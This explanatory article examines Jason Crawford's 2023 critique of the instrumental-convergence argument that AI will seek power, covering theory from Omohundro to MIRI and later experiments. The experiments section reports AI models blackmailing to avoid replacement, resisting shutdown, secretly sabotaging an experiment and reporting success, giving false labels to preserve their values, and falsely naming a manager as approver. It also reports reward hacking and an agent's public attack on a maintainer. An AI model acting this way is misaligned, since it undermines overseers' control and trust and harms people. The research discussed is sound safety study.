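# Jason Crawford's critique of the argument that AI will seek power

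## The argument that AI will seek power, 2008 to 2023

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In AI safety, it is the usual reason for expecting that a capable AI might seek power without being asked to. The argument assumes only that the AI has a goal and is competent enough to work out what would help achieve it, not that it is malicious or conscious. People who accept this argument still disagree about how far such an AI would go, from taking some extra computing time to taking over the world.

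Jason Crawford writes about the history and philosophy of progress on the blog The Roots of Progress. In 2023 he thought that reckless or malicious use of AI could carry unacceptable risks. On July 5, 2023, he published an essay on the argument that AI will seek power. Its title adapts Carl Sagan's remark that to bake an apple pie from scratch, you must first invent the universe. In Crawford's version, you "must first become dictator of the universe". He argued that neither theory nor experiment had given a strong reason to expect an AI with an everyday goal to seek power, and that only extreme pressure to optimize seemed likely to make it do so.

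### Drives and convergent goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as delivering a cup of coffee. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal, as a traveller wants a plane ticket only to get somewhere. Here, "want" means that the system steers toward an outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way, whether or not it feels anything.

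The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the power-seeking argument its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper he posted in late 2007 and published in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show the same few tendencies, which he called drives and defined as present "unless explicitly counteracted". So from the start the claim was about default behavior, and it left room for designers to build systems that behaved differently.

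Omohundro's running example is a robot that plays chess. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk*, he began with self-improvement. A better search algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to find one. But a robot that rewrites itself might change its goal by accident, so it also has reason to make the goal explicit as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome.

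Omohundro relied here on a theorem from economics. An agent must act as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and end up where they started. A system that can inspect its own design will tend to remove such flaws, if the repair doesn't take too many resources. Once it has a clear utility function, it will protect that function, because a future version with different goals would serve its current ones poorly. It will also resist being unplugged, because it couldn't pursue its goals once unplugged.

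Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sorted the drives into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. The chess robot would benefit from computing power and from money for chess tutors, and it could get the money by robbing a bank. Its utility function counts only chess wins, so it assigns no penalty to the robbery or to murdering an engineer who tries to unplug the robot. Omohundro proposed giving such systems cooperative goals and constraining them with laws and enforcement, much as human societies handle sociopaths.

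The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, stated the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012). He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine would therefore not necessarily see that maximizing paperclips is silly and stop. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so "many intelligent agents" will probably pursue them. This is weaker than his wording a few lines earlier, "almost any intelligent agent". The intermediate goals he listed are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

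Bostrom qualified nearly every item. Some agents may not need more intelligence of their own, such as those with access to good advice. The sea squirt digests part of its brain once it has cemented itself to a rock. An agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers loses little by having slightly incoherent beliefs, which weakens Omohundro's argument that the risk of being exploited pushes agents toward perfect rationality. An agent may change its final goals on purpose, for instance to make its promises credible. And an agent that has strong rivals, or lacks easy ways to get resources, may not find it worthwhile to gather more.

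Bostrom did argue that acquisition could be unlimited in one case, where a superintelligence has no serious rivals and can build self-replicating space probes. Launching a single successful probe would then gain it a large part of the reachable universe. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use the surplus resources for better calculations and thicker defences. Bostrom thought this might go on indefinitely, despite steeply diminishing returns.

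### A cup of coffee in four steps

Crawford condensed this literature into four steps, which he illustrated with examples about chess, coffee and the digits of π. In the coffee example, someone sends a very capable robot to fetch a coffee.

The robot could plan the errand better with better hardware or software, so it has some reason to upgrade itself. This reasoning applies more naturally to playing chess or calculating π, where extra computing power directly produces more wins or more digits.

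The coffee robot also has a reason to protect itself, because it won't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off, blocks the door, or fools it into believing that it already has. Crawford quotes the field's slogan, "you can't get the coffee if you're dead". An earlier Scientific American article describes the robot disabling its own off switch, or even killing anyone who might interfere.

Changing the robot's goal would also stop it from fetching the coffee. Suppose its owner decides on tea instead and starts to reprogram it. Reprogramming would leave the robot's current goal unmet, so the robot has a reason to prevent the change.

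Resources, influence and power help with all of this, but making one cup of coffee takes few resources. A machine that calculates π without end can use every new data centre for its final goal, while the coffee robot could use one only to upgrade or defend itself. If those steps aren't worth the trouble for a cup of coffee, gathering power isn't either. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. Others had noticed this before Crawford. The reading list under LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence* includes a December 2022 post by the researcher davidad titled "You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow".

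Crawford then follows these steps to their conclusion. The AI deceives people to get money, copies itself across the internet, sets up its own power supply, attacks potential threats first, and finally sends out probes to collect everything within reach. He points out that most of these examples come from the papers that introduced the idea.

### Three claims that often travel together

The argument runs together three claims of very different strength:

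- Power is useful for most goals.
- Capable agents will therefore seek some power.
- Capable agents will seek power without limit unless something stops them.

Few people dispute that power is useful, but an agent won't necessarily seek it, because something can help with a goal and still be a poor way of reaching it. One of the best explanations of this is on Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* page, which comes from the side Crawford was criticizing. If you want to get to San Francisco, paying someone $20,000 for a plane ticket is better than staying at home, but paying $400 is better still. To show that agents will converge on a strategy, one has to show that the best available plan for most goals includes it.

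Crawford's essay quotes at length from an Arbital page. Arbital was a wiki about mathematics and AI alignment, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was among its most prolific writers. He is the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would by default kill everyone, though Crawford's essay never names him. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* puts his contribution at about a quarter of a million words. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, LessWrong's guide to the material, dates most of the good writing to about 2015 to 2017 and credits Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others. The page Crawford quotes has no byline, but a citation entry at the Social Science Research Council lists Yudkowsky as its author. It is fair to read Crawford as answering Yudkowsky's position, though the page was several years old by then.

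The Arbital page also gives an exact condition under which an agent would use every joule of energy it can get. Write E[U | π] for how well an agent expects to do, by its own utility function U, if it follows plan π. The condition is that for every plan π₁, there is another plan π₂ that uses one more joule and has E[U | π₂] > E[U | π₁]. A strict maximizer would use the extra joule however small the gain. The page describes an exception, an agent that is penalized for large effects on the world and has a goal that a bounded effort can satisfy. Such an agent would take only what its task needs, but engineers would have to build it that way deliberately, and if they failed, it would again use all the energy it could get. The page adds that convergence is a fact about the space of possible designs, not a prediction of what laboratories will build.

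Crawford mainly disputes the claim that AI will seek power without limit. He calls this the "extreme view", on which nobody today could safely use an advanced AI because even sending it for coffee risks a takeover. He accepts as a plain intuition that power is useful, and he thinks a well-known 2021 theorem on optimal policies adds little to that intuition. He is less settled on the middle claim. He denies that a plan for fetching coffee must include security measures, and he calls power-seeking AI "no more than a thought experiment". Yet he expects sufficiently intelligent systems to game rules and to deceive others for advantage. An AI that deceives its users to gain influence its task doesn't require is already seeking some power, so he seems to concede part of the middle claim.

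Crawford summarizes instrumental convergence as "there are no safe goals", which goes further than Bostrom or Arbital. Omohundro comes closest to this extreme view. He told his audience in 2008 that the argument covered almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those discussed at the conference, and that even a chess-playing system would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful.

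### The argument as MIRI now puts it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published its current version of the argument, *The Problem*, in 2025. Rob Bensinger was the main writer, and Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it. *The Problem* starts from competence at long tasks. It argues that because events keep disrupting plans, a system can finish a long project only if it anticipates obstacles, works around them and keeps pursuing its objective. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics at once when an opponent interferes, without ever changing its aim.

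For a system that is moving a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is an attempt to shut the system down or change its goal. The surest way to deal with obstacles, including those that nobody has thought of yet, will often be to control as much as possible. On this account, developers can't remove the danger and keep the usefulness, because both come from the system's persistence.

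MIRI applies the claim about unlimited power to a narrower class of systems than Omohundro did, namely AI that far surpasses humans and has ended up with the wrong goals. MIRI also doubts that developers could give such a system a simple goal like getting coffee. It argues that current training methods produce unpredictable substitutes for the goals developers intend. This moves the argument away from Crawford's examples, because even if someone showed that a coffee goal was perfectly safe, MIRI would reply that nobody knows how to give an AI that goal.

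### Why it mattered in 2023

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The philosopher David Thorstad mentions both when he introduces the debate, and in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* he calls power-seeking a leading reason for such concern. In July Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told a US Senate hearing that human-level AI could lead to catastrophe, including extinction.

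Crawford saw instrumental convergence as a key part of the case for slowing or halting AI, because it counters the reassurances that an AI will pursue only the goals we give it and that we can switch it off and fix it if it misbehaves. If almost any goal leads a capable AI to resist correction, trial and error stops working when it matters most, and there is a case for stopping until someone has a method that works the first time. Monitoring, testing and repair look much more adequate if capable AIs merely take somewhat more than they should.

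Before making his own case, Crawford cleared away some objections that he thought too weak.

He answers the objection that AI is "just software" or "just math" by saying that it already does things that until recently only conscious beings could do. He argues that doing them differently doesn't change the outcome, just as an airplane flies without flapping its wings. He also warns optimists, presumably including himself, that the more good they expect from AI's intelligence, the more harm they should think it capable of.

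Crawford answers the objection that a program has no goals with a broad definition. A system seeks a goal if it can take actions toward a target state of the world, so even a thermostat qualifies. He thought ChatGPT did not have goals by this definition in 2023. But systems that did would be so valuable that he found it hard to imagine nobody would build them, and people were already trying. Two years later, MIRI wrote that the leading companies were explicitly aiming at goal-oriented behaviour.

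Crawford argues that AI can be dangerous even if it does only what we tell it. He points out that bridges have no will of their own, but some still collapse. Programmers know that a computer does exactly what you tell it, which is often not what you wanted.

The last objection is that AI faults are ordinary bugs, which ordinary testing will catch. In response, Crawford borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who likens deep neural networks to traffic or financial markets, where the standard engineering remedies are not enough. He also cites real cases from a 2020 DeepMind collection of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, but the robot flipped the red block over instead. Another system,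 meant to grasp an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that the human judge thought it had succeeded.

Crawford took these cases seriously, as a new form of the principal-agent problem, in which agents don't serve the people they act for. But the familiar examples are lawyers who pad their bills and doctors who order needless procedures, and they don't try to take over the world. He asked what evidence there was that an AI would.

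## The evidence Crawford reviewed in 2023 and what has been found since

Crawford looked for evidence of power-seeking in every theoretical and experimental source he could find, including everything that two broad 2022 reviews of AI risk had cited on the subject. He found one theorem and three experiments. He concluded that power-seeking had "neither a strong theoretical nor empirical basis", though he allowed that it might still emerge in larger models. Three years later, his description of the theorem still seems mostly accurate, but the experimental evidence has changed a good deal.

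### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked whether a machine would need anything like a human survival instinct to seek power. They worked with Markov decision processes, which are model worlds of separate states. Each state carries a reward, and the agent's actions determine which state comes next, perhaps with some randomness. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

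A small example shows the main idea. An agent stands before two doors. The left door leads to shutdown, and the right door leads to a room from which the agent can enter any one of three other end states. It stays forever in whichever end state it enters, and it cares only about its long-run reward. Suppose the rewards for the four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right door is the better choice three times in four. With 99 end states behind the right door, that rises to 99 times in 100.

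The theorem is about rearrangements of rewards, so it doesn't require them to be drawn at random. If shutdown has a reward of 10 and the other three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the agent will shut itself down. But only 6 of the 24 ways to assign these rewards put the 10 on shutdown, and the other 18 favor the right door. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Roughly, if the options behind one choice include a relabelled copy of the options behind another, then at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards will favor the first choice as the second. This is what they mean by "most reward functions".

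They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without bound as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn evenly from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the room behind the right door has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

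In Pac-Man, death leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. An optimal player would therefore avoid immediate death under most reward functions, including ones very different from the game's real score. From results like this, Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also noted that their results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers don't pick reward functions at random.

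Crawford read the theorem as showing only that an agent is more likely to do well on a random reward function if it heads for a larger part of the state space. He thought this added little to the intuition that "it's better to have options". His summary is fair, but it gives too little weight to one result. Sceptics had dismissed the whole worry as anthropomorphism, and the theorem shows that a tendency to avoid shutdown can come from the structure of the choices alone.

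One reader of the essay thought Crawford was asking for the wrong kind of support. The reader considered the informal case already strong, since people with goals seek money and collaborators because resources help with almost everything. Similarly, people had good reason to expect dropped objects to fall long before anyone had a mathematical theory of gravity. This argument is good support for the claim that agents will seek some power, but poor support for the claim that they will seek it without limit, since most people who want money stop well short of trying to own everything.

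Later work tried to make the theorem more applicable to real systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 extension by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who argued that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The paper also reports Turner's later argument that trained systems don't generally aim at reward. If he is right, a theorem about reward-maximizing policies is an unreliable guide to what those systems will do.

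### How much the thesis predicts

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to keep what was right in the idea without relying on the special assumptions of reinforcement learning. An agent in this framework faces a tree of choices and chance events, and it has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the final outcomes. Tarsney considers an agent whose goals are almost entirely unknown. If one option offers everything another does and more, this agent is more likely to choose the larger option. It is practically certain to do so if the larger option extends the smaller in every direction, as extra money or computing power might.

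Real choices usually involve tradeoffs, and the theory often doesn't settle which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent can choose a "veto" or a "boost". The veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the veto, which guarantees success, to the boost, which succeeds five times in six, while an agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option confers more power, in a sense that predicts the agent's choice, therefore depends on the agent's goals.

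Tarsney finds one important exception, which is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It is at least as good as any alternative for every agent in the framework, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. So the thesis predicts more about AIs with a good chance of gaining such power than about AIs in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. Even with a good chance, an agent may decline if its prospects are already very good. This is roughly true of the coffee robot, which can almost certainly deliver the coffee without controlling anything.

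Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful and asks what would justify the strongest claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs would lack any such concerns or override them.

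Thorstad argues that the 2021 theorem doesn't show this. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, avoiding shutdown would make it harder to stop, but that doesn't explain why the AI would be trying. An agent could, for example, seek power in the theorem's sense to save the whales.

He also asks what would happen if engineers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the example with two doors, four such states on the left would make the left door the better choice in 4 cases out of 7. Either agents would prefer Dreamland, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or they would see that its states are much alike, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict behavior.

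Thorstad's most serious objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the values it has. He gives the example that he would help an old lady across the street. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but it isn't luck that he doesn't rob her. He expects a capable AI with reasonable training to be similar. MIRI would dispute this, so the disagreement is about what training does to an AI's goals, which the theorem can't settle.

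### The three early experiments

The oldest experiment on Crawford's list is a 2020 study by OpenAI. Two pairs of agents played hide-and-seek in a virtual world with walls, boxes and ramps, and earned rewards only for hiding or seeking successfully. Over tens of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in a room with boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, so the hiders learned to take the ramps into the room first. In the most advanced strategy, the hiders locked every movable object in place at the start of the game.

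Joe Carlsmith, who wrote one of the two 2022 reviews, read this as evidence that AIs discover the usefulness of acquiring resources. Crawford thought it weak evidence at best, because the game had opponents and directly useful tools, and the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers had learned to use them. He added that a smarter agent might plan further ahead, so the hiders' earlier restraint wasn't strong evidence of safety either. The study does show that training can produce control of resources that nobody asked for, but it showed this in a zero-sum contest, which an errand for coffee normally isn't.

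In 2022 the AI developer Anthropic used language models to write many test questions for other language models, including some about wealth, survival or a change of goals. In one, the developers propose to replace the model's core goal with an equally helpful one, and the model must either agree or object. The researchers concluded that instrumental subgoals were an emerging problem in current models. Crawford replied that a system trained mostly on human writing will naturally express human preferences for money and survival, and that choosing such an answer is very different from secretly planning to get those things while working on something else.

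The remaining evidence comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In a more famous story from the same period, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and claimed to be blind. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for GPT-4. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

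Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish between what a system can do (capability) and what it tends to do (propensity). The GPT-4 result is mainly about capability. It was reassuring about GPT-4, but it was weak evidence of what a more capable successor would tend to do.

Crawford contrasted this limited evidence with the many observed cases of reward hacking. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race, and a simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The contrast was real in 2023, but simple systems would probably show it whether or not advanced ones were going to seek power. Trial and error can find a reward hack because the reward comes immediately. Gaining power usually helps only later, as part of a longer plan, and the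 systems of the time were poor planners.

Power-seeking and reward hacking can also look alike. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a test in which language models played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. They list the study under power-seeking because researchers often measure power-seeking by whether a model wins through illegitimate means. But o3 gained nothing from cheating that would outlast the game, so its behavior fits reward hacking better.

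### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known later evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company that could read all messages and send its own. In the main version, it had instructions to serve American interests. It then read that the company was changing direction and that an executive would replace it that afternoon with a system with different goals. It also read in other emails that the executive was having an affair.

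The researchers also ran a version in which the model was threatened with replacement but there was no conflict over goals. In another version, the model was in no danger of replacement but could leak confidential designs to a rival firm that shared its goal. They ran each version 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
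|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the models faced neither a threat nor a goal conflict, none blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick. Direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Many models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments, because it shows that a model can give the right moral reasons and still act against them. Thorstad had asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and took its sensible refusal as a sign that language models understand which goals don't justify every means of achieving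 them.

Blackmail to avoid replacement is power-seeking in a modest sense, because the model goes outside its task to keep its position. The leaks are different, because the researchers made clear that leaking would gain the model no influence. The results from tests where replacement was the only threat also fit the classic theory poorly. The new system had the same goals, so an agent that cared only about those goals had little reason to resist. Anthropic found that some models distrusted the description of their successor, while others asserted that self-preservation was critical. It suspected a mixture of causes. Crawford's point about human writing could apply here too, though these models acted on the preference as well as stating it.

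Much of the dispute concerns how artificial the situation was. The emails implied that honest persuasion had already failed, that nobody senior could be reached, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes Aengus Lynch, who led the study, as saying he tried hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude and was then shocked that they worked on other companies' models. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers.

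Summerfield and colleagues compare such studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They argue that the blackmail scenario shows models can produce such behavior but is little evidence of how often they would in a less contrived setting. They also suspect that menacing cover stories make ordinary confusion over conflicting instructions look sinister.

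Lynch replied in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the model could always choose to accept being replaced. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends the general approach but calls for a way to measure how strongly a prompt pushes a model toward extreme actions. Researchers could then compare test prompts with the prompts that businesses write.

The control runs address part of the criticism by showing that the threat and the goal conflict caused the behavior, but they can't show how often real agents will face anything similar. Anthropic conceded that placing all the important clues side by side may have encouraged the models to use them. However, when the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it judged the situation real and 6.5% of those where it judged it a test. Its stated judgments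 may not reflect what drove its behavior, but greater realism doesn't obviously eliminate the problem.

In other tests, some models have sometimes resisted being shut down. Together with the blackmail results, this makes Crawford's description of power-seeking AI as "no more than a thought experiment" out of date for modest forms of power. None of these experiments shows a model trying to gain power without limit.

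### Newer models and agents in everyday use

Developers have since trained newer models to do better on the blackmail test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress in its recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. However, at least some of the improvement seems to depend on the model recognizing that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed in the original scenario, but it did so about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

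Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures. In one simulation, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw its consent, and its managers overrule it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly. The motive looks more like moral objection than a desire for power, but the agent still made a decision that belonged to its managers.

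A second experiment comes closer to the old prediction that an AI will protect its goals. Researchers asked models to label whether another AI had followed its instructions, in cases where it had refused on ethical grounds. When an honest label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 3.3%. Models from other developers showed much smaller effects, but the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about. So some models will act to preserve values they share, at least when they can do it by giving a one-word false label.

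The study's clearest case of power-seeking comes from a single simulation in which Gemini worked as a cybersecurity agent. It read that a coming review might restrict its autonomy, then deployed unauthorized security procedures and falsely listed its manager as the approver. It also deleted files after learning that it could lose write access for such deployments. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for striking failures and tuned their scenarios to particular models, so these cases show that such behavior can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

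Ordinary use now also provides evidence. The goal-directed systems that Crawford expected in 2023 now exist, and companies and private users give agents tools and wide permissions. In 2025 Summerfield and colleagues cited an estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can carry out on their own was doubling every seven months. Longer tasks require more of the persistence that MIRI considers dangerous.

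AI agents have made at least one real attempt at coercion. An agent running on the OpenClaw software published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib after he rejected the agent's code. Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an effort to make him reverse the decision. It was a small bid for influence by an agent with little other leverage.

If agents routinely took money, permissions or computing power that their tasks didn't need, people would have many chances to notice. A record of ordinary errands without such behavior is therefore evidence against the view that, at today's level of ability, nearly any goal leads to power-seeking. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that could take over. An agent that wanted unlimited power but had no realistic way to get it might also do its errands properly, because it would lose everything if it tried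 and failed. Tarsney's exception concerns agents that do have a realistic way to get such power, and nobody has yet been able to observe one. Researchers can give today's models that opportunity only in simulation, where the models may recognize the test.

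## Extreme optimization: Crawford's main objection and the replies

Even if power is useful for nearly everything, that doesn't explain why an AI sent for coffee would go to the trouble of getting power. Crawford could think of only one explanation: extreme optimization pressure, a relentless push toward the best possible score, with no point at which the result is good enough. He noted that well-known arguments for instrumental convergence often depend on such pressure.

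One of Crawford's two cases comes from Bostrom. An AI has the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. It makes them, then uses spare resources to verify that they meet the specification. It keeps running more tests, and acquires more resources so that it can continue. Bostrom granted that each test would be worth much less than the one before, but thought that an agent with no better option would carry on anyway.

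The other case, from Arbital, is an AI whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed. For any plan with a 99.9% chance of success, another plan has a 99.99% chance and uses up one more star. The AI takes the star and also builds fortresses around the button.

Crawford replied that nobody needs a button-presser to go from 99.999% certainty to 99.9999%, or has an economic reason to build one that would try. A star has other uses, he argued, so using it to make a button press more certain would be a terrible return on investment. He expected people to build AIs that understand this. Even the proverbial paperclip factory would be run for profit, so it would avoid flooding the market.

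### What a small cost does

Suppose that in the paperclip case, success is worth 100 points to the AI, there is a 1% chance it has failed, and each check halves that chance. Before any checks, the AI's expected score is 99 points. The first check raises it by 0.5 points, the second by 0.25, the third by 0.125 and the fourth by 0.0625.

If each check subtracts 0.1 points from the AI's score, the AI stops after three, because the fourth would subtract more than it adds. If success is worth 1,000,000 points and the penalty is still 0.1, it stops after sixteen, so making the goal ten thousand times more important adds only thirteen checks. With no penalty, it never stops, because every check adds something. This favors Crawford, since any penalty above zero, however small, is enough to stop the AI.

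The example assumes that every check works as well as the last. In practice, a fifth look through the same camera will probably miss whatever the fourth missed. An AI with 1,000,000 points at stake could justify giving up as many as 10,000 to remove the doubt in some other way, perhaps with a better camera or a second laboratory. Its choice depends on how much it values success compared with what it would have to give up to be more certain of it.

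The same reasoning applies to the star. Going from five nines to six raises the chance of success by 0.000009, so an AI that also valued the star would use it only if it valued the button more than about 111,000 times as much. But an AI that cares only about the button has no other use for the star, so it gives up nothing by using it. The opportunity cost that Crawford points to falls on humans, and it restrains the AI only if the AI's goal takes it into account.

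### Who puts the cost in

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI, made much the same point when Crawford posted a draft of the essay for comment. He compared the AI to a student who checks the answers to a college entrance exam for the sixth time because the stakes are high and the remaining time has no other use. An AI will stop at a reasonable point only if someone has given it a large enough penalty for continuing. The goal also needs careful wording. If nobody specifies exactly 32 paperclips, the AI may make 32,000 to ensure that 32 of them are fine.

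Mowshowitz thinks a bounded goal with penalties for costs and side effects "could work", and Crawford recommends resource and efficiency constraints on everything a sufficiently advanced AI does. They agree on the remedy but disagree about how hard it will be to implement. Crawford expects a commercially sensible AI to understand costs, while Mowshowitz thinks designers have to add the right costs deliberately, and that their safeguards become more likely to fail as the AI gets better at finding ways around them.

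The AI could get around a penalty on spending by making a profit. Suppose the paperclip AI finds a way to earn 0.15 points' worth of resources for every 0.1 it spends. If its designers penalize only net spending, each round of earning raises its score by 0.05, so it has a reason to go on forever. If they give it no credit for profits, it could still earn enough to offset the resources each check uses, so checking would again carry no penalty. They could instead penalize everything it spends, whatever it earns. That closes this gap, but it also discourages the profitable spending that a business might want the AI to do. Mowshowitz objects more broadly that sufficient corrections do make a system worse at achieving its goals.

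He also pointed out that people often choose open-ended goals, such as the most clicks, engagement or money. Crawford's paperclip factory then works against his own argument, because an AI that understands return on investment will make any profitable investment, and some kinds of power are very profitable. It just won't spend a star's resources on a button. Mowshowitz's examples from human history include oil companies that overthrew governments. Most companies don't do this, partly because laws, rivals and the risk of failure make it a bad investment. Those limits would also restrain a profit-seeking AI, as long as it couldn't easily get past them.

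The return-on-investment argument is therefore a strong reply to the claim that an AI would keep checking endlessly, but a weak reply to the claim that it would seek power when that is profitable. Crawford's advice not to give a sufficiently advanced AI any unbounded goal addresses the second claim, but many owners will want to set unbounded goals such as "make the most money".

### A tireless helper

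Mild optimization means pursuing a goal only until the result is good enough or further effort is no longer worthwhile. Arbital considered this strategy before Crawford did, and raised the worry that a mild optimizer might build a subagent, a second AI that works toward the same goal without that restraint. Crawford likened this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who didn't want to flood the room but gave the job of fetching water to a magical servant that wouldn't stop. He called the worry "speculation on top of speculation" and said it was the only counterargument Arbital offered.

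A commenter on LessWrong thought it was much more obvious than that. In the longest reply in the thread *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, the commenter describes an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips in a bin. Its only other concern is that it finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. This AI is too lazy to build a fortress around the bin, but it could rent server time, copy itself, and remove the code that makes it lazy. The commenter compared this to someone who wants to get out of debt, can't concentrate well enough to hold down a desk job, and decides to take Adderall.

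After three checks in the example above, even a perfect helper could gain the lazy AI no more than 0.125 points, the value of removing its remaining doubt. The AI would therefore build a helper only if doing so subtracted less than 0.125 points, barely more than a single check subtracts.

An AI that plans ahead would compare the options before it started. Three checks use up 0.3 and leave 0.125 of doubt, a total loss of 0.425. A perfect helper built at the outset would avoid that whole loss, so the AI could give up as much as 0.425 to build one. With 1,000,000 points at stake, the limit rises only to about 1.75. These are small amounts, but copying software can take very few resources. Crawford is right that the subagent isn't inevitable, but the argument for it needs only one further assumption, that building a helper uses up about as much as a few checks.

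Whether resource and efficiency constraints would prevent extreme optimization also depends on whose resource use the AI counts. The commenter's AI tries to limit only its own effort, so it doesn't count work done by a copy. An AI that counted all the resources used on its behalf would have to include the copy's, and a copy that never stopped would use more than any other option. Crawford's phrase "resource and efficiency constraints" could mean either. Designers who want the protection would need to have the AI count all resources used on its behalf and make sure it doesn't find a way to exclude the copy's.

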